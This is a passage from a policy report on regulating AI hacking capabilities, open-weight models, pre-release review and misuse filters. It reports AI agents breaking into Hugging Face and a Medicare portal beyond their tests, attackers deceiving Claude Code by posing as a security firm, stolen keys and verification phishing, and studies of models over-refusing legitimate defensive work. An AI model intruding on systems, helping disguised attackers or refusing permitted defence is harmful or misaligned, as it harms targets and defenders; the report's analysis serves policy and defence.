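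The law defines catastrophic risk so narrowly that it excludes most hacking. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. A ransomware gang that directs a model step by step would fall outside the cyberattack clause, however much the model helped. The Hugging Face breach wouldn't have met the damage threshold, since the losses were mostly staff time and replaced credentials. Axios' September article reports that state laws don't cover what happened there.

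New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Neither state requires official approval before release.

The table compares how the American and European rules treat two defensive products.

| Rules | GPT-6 Cyber | A small firm's narrow exploit finder | Exemption that might help |
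| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June order and August framework | Probably, but review is voluntary | Only if it passes the secret threshold and the firm volunteers | None for defence, but open models are outside the framework |
| EU AI Act | Probably | Usually not | Scientific research or national security, which rarely fit commercial work |
| California | Probably | No | Risks from information already public in similar form |
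| New York | Probably, from 2027 | No | Much the same as California |

California's exemption for public information would cover a model that explains a well-known exploit, but it would not cover zero-days, since nobody has published them.

All three laws regulate general models and mostly don't cover narrow tools. This is sensible for the five volunteers, who would struggle to write a safety framework. It is less sensible if a harness or a specialised model trained with little compute comes to provide most of the dangerous capability, because compute thresholds are based on the computation used to train a model, not on its hacking ability. The June order's cyber benchmark is better in this respect, though the order can't compel anyone to take the test.

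### Proposals for a statute

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, reached the House on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that increase with the developer's size, including independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. According to Nolan, Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, has argued for oversight by a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. An earlier draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

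OpenAI wants one federal standard to replace state laws, while Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong, according to an article in the Chinese news outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). Google prefers an industry-supported, federally supervised body that would check voluntary audits.

Anthropic has asked for the strongest government powers. In June it proposed mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. According to BestHub, the proposed threshold is more than 10²⁵ operations, plus either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the government should be able to "block or deter" deployments that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but warns against overly broad powers.

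On 30 November, Dario Amodei went further, proposing mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and evaluators who work inside the laboratories, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). Under the plan, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training as well as releases. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic, but *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day.

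The power to block training would be a crude way to control hacking tools. The same training teaches a model to write exploits and to fix bugs, so blocking it would also hold back defense. Officials would also have to predict the model's abilities from smaller or unfinished versions. Blocking a release allows finer choices, such as giving the public a filtered model and vetted defenders a less restricted one. The 60- to 90-day wait needn't slow defenders much at first, because it limits only the use of a model to build its successor.

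### Models that stay inside the company

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, argues that public releases are only part of the problem and that safeguards should also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" (*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, 2026).

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and an internal agent entered the Australian Medicare portal. A review that starts when a company plans a release would have come too late for an unreleased model. The August framework's limits on employee access are useful for a month at most, and a developer may have already used the model internally for many months before submitting it.

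California's law partly fills this gap. Large developers must regularly send summaries to the state of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, although the law's narrow definition of catastrophe still applies. The EU Act is weaker here because its duties generally depend on putting a model on the market. Recital 97 suggests that purely internal use may not count as doing so if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights.

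Requiring approval for every internal use would still be a mistake. A company has to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous. OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux kernel was also internal work, and the repairs would have started later if OpenAI had needed a permit. Rules on containment, monitoring and prompt reporting would address the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches more directly, without requiring officials to approve each experiment.

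### Whether review favours the biggest companies

David Sacks, who advises the White House, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Fortune (2026) reports that in August he had already accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Amodei replied that whether regulation helps incumbents depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down.

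Anthropic's proposed thresholds support that reply for small security firms, since hardly any of them have $500 million in AI revenue. The thresholds help less with a challenger that has just passed that level. If audits and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year, they would take 4% of revenue from a company earning $500 million but 0.1% from one earning $20 billion. Requirements that rise gradually with size, as in the FRONTIER Act, would reduce this problem.

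Sacks's criticism applies more to the existing framework than to a public statute. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, while the big companies have read the rules. Nolan also reports an argument that leaving out open models could push customers towards "government-approved" closed ones. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally favours light regulation, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Publishing the framework would remove some of the incumbents' advantage without weakening the review.

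### How long defenders would wait

A 30-day review is short compared with most regulatory processes, but not compared with the time between AI releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, so a full review would have taken up roughly a third to nearly half of the time between them. During the review, defenders would have had only the older, clearly weaker model.

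Neither defenders nor criminals can use a model during its review, so the delay hurts defenders mainly when attackers already have something comparable. Sacks makes a related argument about China. After the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American systems on several benchmarks, he warned that the United States could lose its lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). American review can't delay a Chinese open model, and an industry adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said such review "was never going to be the right tool" for that.

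The GPT-5.6 launch suggests a way to shorten the delay for defenders. OpenAI's trusted partners had the model throughout the twelve days between the limited preview and the reported approval. The June order instead gives the government 30 days with the model before partners get access. Letting selected defenders start at the same time as the government would avoid most of their delay, but it would also give more people a model that nobody outside the company has finished testing. This change would help the five volunteers only if they were among those selected.

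A firm deadline protects defenders from long waits, but it can make the review ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan for mandatory testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Under the plan, CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished in time. The strength of the review would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. Allowing extra time only for models with a specific, documented danger would be better than extending the wait for everyone.

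### Secret criteria

The order classifies the benchmark, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too. Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models are covered, and that the public can't comment on the criteria as it usually can on federal standards. Foreign developers may hesitate to give a model to an American intelligence agency.

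The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret. A good cyber benchmark might contain unpatched flaws and working exploits, and publishing it would help attackers. Developers could also train their models on the questions, which would make the scores meaningless, or train a model to score just below the threshold. These risks don't explain why the government should also hide the kinds of task it tests, the level of danger that worries it, or the steps in the review. OpenAI, for example, publicly describes its Critical rating without releasing the attacks behind it.

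The framework isn't classified. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" something to everyone, but that is a weak reason to withhold the framework from the companies that may have to follow it.

Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to correct. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says developers have limited ability to challenge a designation because the record is classified and there is no defined standard. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A statute could give developers a summary of the reasons for a designation and let a judge examine the classified results in private, as judges already do in some American national security cases.

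## Wide availability, and whether restriction slows attackers

Vetting and government review both assume that keeping a model from most people also keeps it from attackers for long enough to matter. If that assumption is wrong, the five volunteers wait for access while criminals use something nearly as good.

### Saxe's case for wide access

The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argued against restriction in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, published on 1 July, the day Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came back. He says a new hacking ability isn't obviously bad for safety, because developers can use the same model to find and fix a bug before an attacker does. He thinks the effect depends on who adopts the ability and how fast.

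He thinks defenders are well placed in that race because they far outnumber attackers, own far more AI chips, and control the software and networks under attack. Control is probably the biggest advantage. The volunteers can check a new version of the document library before anyone else sees it, and one patch protects every hospital that installs it. Outnumbering attackers matters less, since an attacker can pick a single weak target. A bank's chips also don't help the volunteers unless the bank uses some of them on the library.

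Saxe also argues that defenders have more to gain from AI than attackers. Defenders are already losing, which gives them a strong motive to adopt it quickly, while skilled, well-funded attackers can already get into any organisation with traditional methods. This argument is persuasive about intelligence services but less so about people who couldn't break in before. Trail of Bits' zlib experiment suggested that AI can substitute for expertise, so the number of capable attackers may grow even if the best ones hardly improve.

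Saxe's next premise is that attackers already have powerful AI. Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and an attacker can strip out their safety training and train them further for hacking. He thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams will watch for them and block them.

Saxe concludes that AI companies should make their best security abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. Users wouldn't have to qualify for access first, but they could still lose it. The argument has some tension, because monitoring can catch few attackers if most of them avoid closed models. Saxe could answer that they stay away because of the monitoring.

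He also concludes that American companies should release stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would help attackers work unobserved, but he worries more about dependence on China. He asks readers to imagine that 80% of AI use in liberal democracies ran on models under China's indirect control, and that those models executed commands on production servers. He gives no example of a Chinese model sabotaging its user, and a company that runs a downloaded copy can restrict what the model does. The worry is still reasonable, because nobody can easily inspect a large model for hidden behaviour.

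In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) also wants more American open-weight models but emphasizes making them safer. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) defends a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

### What a few months could buy

Someone who favours restriction can accept that open models will catch up and still want the delay. Suppose a new closed model can find 20 serious flaws in the document library, and an equally good open model appears five months later. If the volunteers get the closed model on the first day and fix 15 flaws before then, an attacker with the open model finds the remaining five. If everybody gets the closed model on the first day, attackers can look for all 20 while the volunteers are still fixing the first few. But if the volunteers never get access, all 20 flaws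 are still there when the open model appears, so the delay has only postponed the attack.

So restriction helps most when vetted access reaches the people who maintain the code, and when they can repair it quickly.

Vetting also makes attacks harder. A criminal who wants OpenAI's Red tier has to present a convincing company, get past the business check, and avoid looking suspicious to the monitors while working. This is possible, but it takes time and leaves evidence.

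The last part of the reply is that a developer can't take back an open-weight model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that the developer of a closed model can improve its safeguards, ban users or withdraw it, and that publishing the weights gives up those options permanently. This is a strong objection to releasing a more dangerous open model, but a much weaker one to Saxe's case for closed models, since a company that regrets wide access can narrow it again.

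A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory safety reviews must come with a ban on models that fail, including open models. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread around the world "in minutes", so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers.

### How far open models trail

Much of this disagreement depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the best public estimate. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks such as reverse engineering and exploiting websites. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

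AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real company's network should be harder to attack.

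Overall, AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and they tried again.

The open models were also cheaper. At list prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though repetition doesn't help with a step the model can't do at all.

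AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If the same lag held, an open equivalent would arrive between August and November 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, got an early indication by testing Kimi K3, Moonshot's successor to the model in Anthropic's replication test, on exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. According to the news site The Decoder, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, while Kimi K3 scored far lower and couldn't complete the hardest levels. It still beat GLM-5.2, and its safeguards didn't block exploit development.

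The gap therefore varies a lot with the task. There was none on the simple jobs in Amazon's report, but it was still large on browser exploits. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models have made the whole question of restriction moot. He is probably right about routine bug-finding but premature about the most advanced exploits.

For GPT-6 Cyber, a lag of 4 to 7 months would give defenders until some time between March and June 2027.

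### Which models attackers use

Saxe's claim that attackers avoid monitored services is only partly true. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. The operators had told the model that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Anthropic closed their accounts and warned the victims, which is roughly the response Saxe wants, but only after the group had broken in.

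Other attackers use open-weight models. The same month, Google described malware that APT28, a Russian military intelligence group, had used in Ukraine. The malware sent requests to Qwen, a Chinese model hosted on Hugging Face, and ran the commands that came back. The company running the model could have cut the attackers off, but the attackers could have avoided that by hosting Qwen themselves.

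Reports like these can't show which kind of model attackers prefer, because they are bound to overrepresent closed models. Anthropic can see someone misusing Claude, but no company monitors a criminal running Kimi on a private machine.

In July, Saxe read the evidence as showing that AI had mostly helped attackers with things they already did, especially reconnaissance and tricking people. He saw no sign of the crisis that supporters of restriction had implied. Others also think the danger is overstated. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes several security professionals who object to fatalistic predictions, including Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Martin said that Dario Amodei's scenario of AI agents taking over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months was "not a credible warning".

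The lack of a crisis is weak evidence against restriction, though, because Anthropic's limits on its Mythos models may have helped to prevent one.

Google's later findings are also less reassuring. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's researchers see hackers getting better at using AI to study patches and exploit critical bugs. The researchers think attackers may find this easier than looking for zero-days. They cite a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that an autonomous research agent had found. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more had joined within a week.

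Google doesn't say that those six groups used AI. But an attacker who starts from a published patch doesn't need a model that can find new flaws, and an open-weight model may well be good enough. Restricting the strongest models probably does little against this kind of attack.

### How many flaws attackers exploit

If better AI were helping attackers on a large scale, they should be exploiting more vulnerabilities. The security firm VulnCheck catalogues flaws with evidence of real attacks. In 2026 it found that the share of recorded flaws being exploited stayed at about 1.4%, even as the total number recorded more than doubled.

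Defenders are worse off when the number of flaws doubles, even if the share that attackers exploit stays at 1.4%, because 1.4% of 50,000 flaws is 700 and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. A hospital that uses the affected products has to deal with twice as many dangerous flaws, and the extra 49,300 that nobody attacks don't make its job any easier.

| Period | Flaws recorded | Flaws newly found to be under attack | Share |
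| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of 2025 | 48,150 | 884 | 1.8% |
| January to June 2026 | about 35,000 | 495 | 1.4% |
| 1 January to 13 November 2026 | 100,222 | 1,363 | 1.4% |

The 2025 count of exploited flaws comes from VulnCheck, and the half-year count comes from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the November figures and the number of flaws recorded in 2025, which comes from a different counter. The 35,000 is 495 divided by 1.4%.

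The share has not been very steady over a longer period. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* puts it at 1.9% in the first half of 2025, and Garrity found 2.7% in late 2023. By mid-November 2026, the number of exploited flaws was already 54% higher than in all of 2025, but the number of recorded flaws had grown about twice as fast.

Garrity, who works at VulnCheck, looked only at the first half of the year. Newly exploited flaws rose 10% from the previous six months, while recorded flaws rose 45%, and he concluded that the impact of AI had been "real but modest". The November total casts doubt on that conclusion. If VulnCheck counted the same way both times, it added another 868 exploited flaws in the next four and a half months, at more than twice the daily rate of the first half.

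Some of that rise may come from closer monitoring. VulnCheck runs decoy computers with real vulnerabilities and records who attacks them. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that the firm published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a free program for patient records, on 8 November, and that attackers began exploiting five of them on the decoys within 24 hours. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, none of which appears in the US government's catalogue. Without the decoys, VulnCheck might have missed these attacks too. The attacks were real, however, and an estimated 100,000 medical providers use the software.

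Another weakness of the percentage is that recorded flaws have multiplied, partly because more organisations gained the right to register them. For this reason, Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide exploited flaws by recorded ones. The raw number of exploited flaws is also rising. Google's stricter tally reached 141 between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Rapid7 (2026), another security firm, found that exploited flaws of high or critical severity more than doubled in 2025.

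Attackers have also become faster. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

None of these counts records which tools the attackers used. Criminals using better AI would produce a rise like this, but so would defenders using AI to find and publish many more flaws for attackers to choose from. Flaws found with AI don't seem unusually dangerous. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 that Garrity traced, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws.

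### Cobalt Strike and other leaks

Criminals have used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool, in ransomware attacks, even though its vendor checks buyers. The tool lets testers imitate an intruder who is already inside a network. A small program on each compromised machine runs commands sent from a server that the tester controls. In April 2023, Microsoft linked pirated copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

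That spring Microsoft, the tool's owner Fortra, and an association of healthcare security teams won an American court order that let them disrupt the criminals' servers. In June 2024, police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency reported 690 internet addresses in 27 countries to the companies hosting them, and 593 (86%) were offline by the end of the week. In March 2025, Fortra said that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years and that the partners had seized more than 200 malicious domains.

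The campaign clearly made pirated Cobalt Strike harder to use. It is less clear that the campaign prevented many break-ins, because Fortra counted copies of its own product, and some attackers had already moved to alternatives such as Sliver, which is free and open source. Vetting and enforcement made attackers' work harder, but by no more than the effort of switching to another tool.

Enforcement would be harder against a misused open-weight model than against Cobalt Strike. A Cobalt Strike server has to talk to the machines it controls, so investigators can find it by scanning the internet. Someone who uses an open-weight model to write an exploit can do it on an offline private computer. Closed models are easier to protect than Cobalt Strike was, since customers never receive a copy they could pirate.

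Outsiders can still gain access to a restricted model. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems, and Anthropic said it was investigating. If contractors also have access, more people can reach the model than a short customer list suggests. Anthropic could shut off this kind of access once it knew about it, but it could not undo a theft of the weights.

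The National Security Agency suffered a loss of that kind with EternalBlue, a Windows exploit it had kept secret. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a patch. In May, criminals used the exploit to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. Defenders had had roughly two months to install the patch. This is a discouraging precedent for relying on a short delay, although defenders in 2017 had no AI to help them.

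### Where export controls can still act

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the Biden administration's short-lived rule on model weights covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials judged at the time that the benefits of publishing weights were greater than the risks.

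The history of export controls supports Khawam's caution. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that controls on software and data have done far worse than controls on physical goods. In June, for example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order against Anthropic and advertised it as a model that any business in any country could download, according to Lawfare.

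A government could require developers to get a licence before they publish a model's weights. In the United States, this might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system. An American licensing requirement also wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who make most of the capable open-weight models.

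Restricting chips is more promising because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and a crackdown on large-scale distillation (copying a model through its answers), but not a ban on open-weight models themselves. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these measures, since free Chinese models compete with its own.

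Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, computing power that China reportedly accesses remotely could increase its supply by at least 60% in 2026. The act itself could bring such access under export controls. A US rule in force since 19 November controls the hardware instead, by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

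Chip controls could lengthen the gap, but they slow a Chinese model that would help hospitals find bugs as much as one that would help criminals, and they have no effect on models people have already downloaded. According to a commentary in Just Security, export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed when developers around the world keep releasing and adapting open weights.

The Chinese government has more direct power over these releases than the US government does. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping encouraged open source and called for "security and controllability". China's October draft controls would not apply to models already published.

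Fewer open releases would hurt defenders too. Lawfare describes a company that investigated an attack with an open-weight model on its own hardware. It finished in hours work that usually takes days, without sending sensitive data to anyone else. If the United States banned foreign open-weight models, a company like this would have to delete its copy, while an attacker abroad could keep using the same model.

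## Whether a rule or a filter can tell a defender from an attacker

Restricting a security tool helps only if someone can tell which of the people asking for it are defenders. An official who licenses an exploit finder has to predict what the foreign buyer will do with it. A court trying someone for breaking into a system has to find out whether the owner agreed. A company that vets its customers has to recognise impostors, and a government that reviews a model before release has to judge whether the model's safeguards stop attackers without stopping everyone else. Wide availability avoids this problem at first because everyone gets access. Even Saxe's version requires companies to tell the two apart eventually, since he wants them to ban abusers, but they can wait until they have seen what a user does.

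An AI company's filter has to distinguish a defender from an attacker almost at once, often from a few paragraphs of text, whereas a court may have a year. The company can use four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can catch | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content of the request | Requests that would do most of an attacker's work | Attacks split into harmless-looking pieces |
| User's identity | People who can't or won't give a real name | Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders |
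| Permission for the target | Attacks on live systems that the user doesn't control | Misuse of flaws found in software that anyone can download |
| Behaviour over time | Long operations and repeated attempts to get past refusals | First offences and work spread over many accounts |

### The content of the request

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue for judging what a request would accomplish and ignoring the reason the user gives. In their example, a user supplies login details for a company's cloud storage and asks a model to download every file whose name mentions passwords or keys, then erase the day's logs. Three leading models refused the task with one introduction and did it with another. Since an attacker can write any introduction, the researchers would rate five other things:

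- how much of an attack the answer would complete
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would take
- how much the answer would help a defender
- how often honest users ask for something similar

Checking a program for flaws contributes little to an attack, while writing exploits for those flaws contributes a lot. If the model also searches the internet for vulnerable targets and runs the exploits on them, it is carrying out nearly the whole attack. A filter based on these ratings could allow the five volunteers' request for a bug report and block the thief's request for the whole attack. It would still work poorly on requests for the exploit, because both the volunteers and the thief want it.

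Experts also disagree about where the line is. In *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), three security specialists rated 430 proofs of concept on a four-step scale, from those that only trigger the flaw to those that already do the damage or need only trivial changes to do it. Any two specialists gave the same rating about half the time. They disagreed 18% of the time about whether a proof of concept belonged in the safer or riskier half of the scale, which is what a filter has to decide.

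The ratings do seem to measure something real. An open-weight DeepSeek model exploited 15 of the 27 flaws in the most dangerous group without help, and 26 when the researchers gave it the proof of concept. In the group rated one step lower, the proof of concept raised its successes only from 14 to 17 out of 24.

A filter that looks at one request at a time also misses an attack split into small tasks, as Linder and colleagues acknowledge. Each task may contribute so little to the attack that refusing it would be unreasonable.

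### Defenders whom filters refused

Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026 while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its responders had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI to work out what the intruder had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands and exploits. The responders then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and used it to rebuild the timeline, identify the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity.

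Hugging Face didn't name the providers or say whether it had applied for vetted access. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) notes that the case doesn't establish that commercial models generally fail people responding to an attack. Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It advised having a capable local model checked and ready before an incident, which is easier for an AI company than for a hospital.

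Researchers who later recreated four steps of the incident to study it had similar trouble. According to *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), cyber safeguards kept them from running GPT-5.6 Sol on two of the steps.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students had made while defending networks in an American college competition. Three models released in 2024 refused 12.2% of requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system, which means changing its settings to make it more secure, and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, but none about reading logs. They refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" nearly three times as often as the rest.

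These rates are probably too high. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, the search labelled 50% as refusals, while human readers labelled 35%. Some refusals were also not clearly mistakes. One student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, and the model could not verify the student's claim that it was for a competition.

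Saebo and colleagues tested ten much newer models. For each of 430 vulnerabilities, they made separate requests for an analysis, a proof of concept and a working exploit. They classified requests for analyses and lower-risk proofs of concept as safe (587 requests) and the rest as risky (703). Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones.

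Those five models achieved this by refusing every proof of concept, including the 157 that the specialists had rated as lower risk, rather than by weighing the danger of each request. GPT-6 Astra had the best balance of the ten, and it came close to following a simple rule of explaining the flaw and refusing everything else. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes helped with proofs of concept, but it refused the lower-risk ones more often than the higher-risk ones (93% against 76%).

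The three open-weight models made the opposite mistake. Each refused at most 10 of its 1,290 requests, and they completed 59 to 64% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check. The models attempted each request only once. The requests also came from a set designed to test the boundary, so refusals should be rarer in a security team's ordinary work.

The companies' filters, rather than the models themselves, produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. If a company knows which customer to trust, it can therefore relax many of its refusals for that customer without training another model.

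### The user's identity

Verifying an account holder's name and employer gives the provider some reason to trust a request, but somebody else may be using the account.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. For a month the campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that a customer's software uses to reach an AI model. The hacktivist's requests were mixed with the key owners' traffic, and the campaign got into at least 14 of 42 targets. An identity check on those accounts would have identified innocent customers.

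Other criminals attack the identity check. One Russian-speaking operation sent victims to a copy of a verification page, which passed their answers on to the real service. The victims completed a genuine check, and the criminals kept the verified session. The same operation attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model.

Genuine credentials can mislead too. One extortionist claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that he or she had also broken into. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were computing undergraduates, and one had been an intern at a security company, so either might have looked like a promising young defender. Ondrejka, who wants defenders to have more access, accepts that intruders can steal verified accounts and that insiders can abuse them.

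Anthropic found none of this hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, which have the tightest controls. That is encouraging, but attackers may have found the older models good enough, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

### Permission for the target

Of the four, permission is the closest to the standard in anti-hacking law, but anyone can claim to have it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an espionage group that did so by posing as a security firm.

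A model that distrusts all claims of authorisation penalises people who are telling the truth. In the competition data, 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition were refused, against 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed those mentions and resubmitted the requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

Newer models vary in how they respond to a user's introduction. Saebo and colleagues gave five models a set of 50 tasks with different introductions, including one claiming to be from a penetration tester with a client's written authorisation. Three models hardly changed their behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 answered fewer safe requests, 37 to 51% depending on the introduction, compared with 53% without one. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests, 21 to 51% compared with 55%. The introductions were only text, so a liar could have used them just as well.

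An agent can also inspect the target, but agents have done this badly. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 harmless practice sites that appeared to be at real organisations' web addresses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused to test any of them. The researchers then inserted vulnerable pages into real government, healthcare, power and transport websites, where they wanted agents to refuse. Six of the eight models refused no more than 5% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 never refused. Agents examined the site first and then declined in only 18 of 800 runs. These models are now several generations old, but disguised addresses still matter because an attacker can make a distant server appear at an address that normally means the user's own computer.

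The researchers suggest always refusing to attack systems in those four sectors, always allowing obvious practice targets, and deciding the rest by context. They admit that most security work falls in the last group. Refusing all healthcare targets would also stop a hospital from testing its own network, which it needs to do more than most organisations.

Users can prove they have permission to attack some targets. Before issuing a security certificate, a certificate company often asks the applicant to place a particular file on the website, which only someone who controls the site should be able to do. An AI company could require the same before its agent attacks an address. If the user mistyped a name, the check would stop the agent from attacking a stranger's server. It wouldn't stop an intruder who had already taken over the site, and a customer who passed it might control only the website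 and not the supplier's server that hosts it.

This kind of proof doesn't work for open-source code, because attackers can download it as easily as volunteers can. Malware analysts have a similar problem, since they can't realistically get a letter of authorization from the malware's author.

### Behaviour over time

A company that keeps a record of a user's requests can sometimes recognise an attack that it would miss by looking at each request alone. Asking for help to list the machines on a network is ordinary administration, but it looks more suspicious if the same user then asks how to use a stolen password on each machine and how to copy out the customer database.

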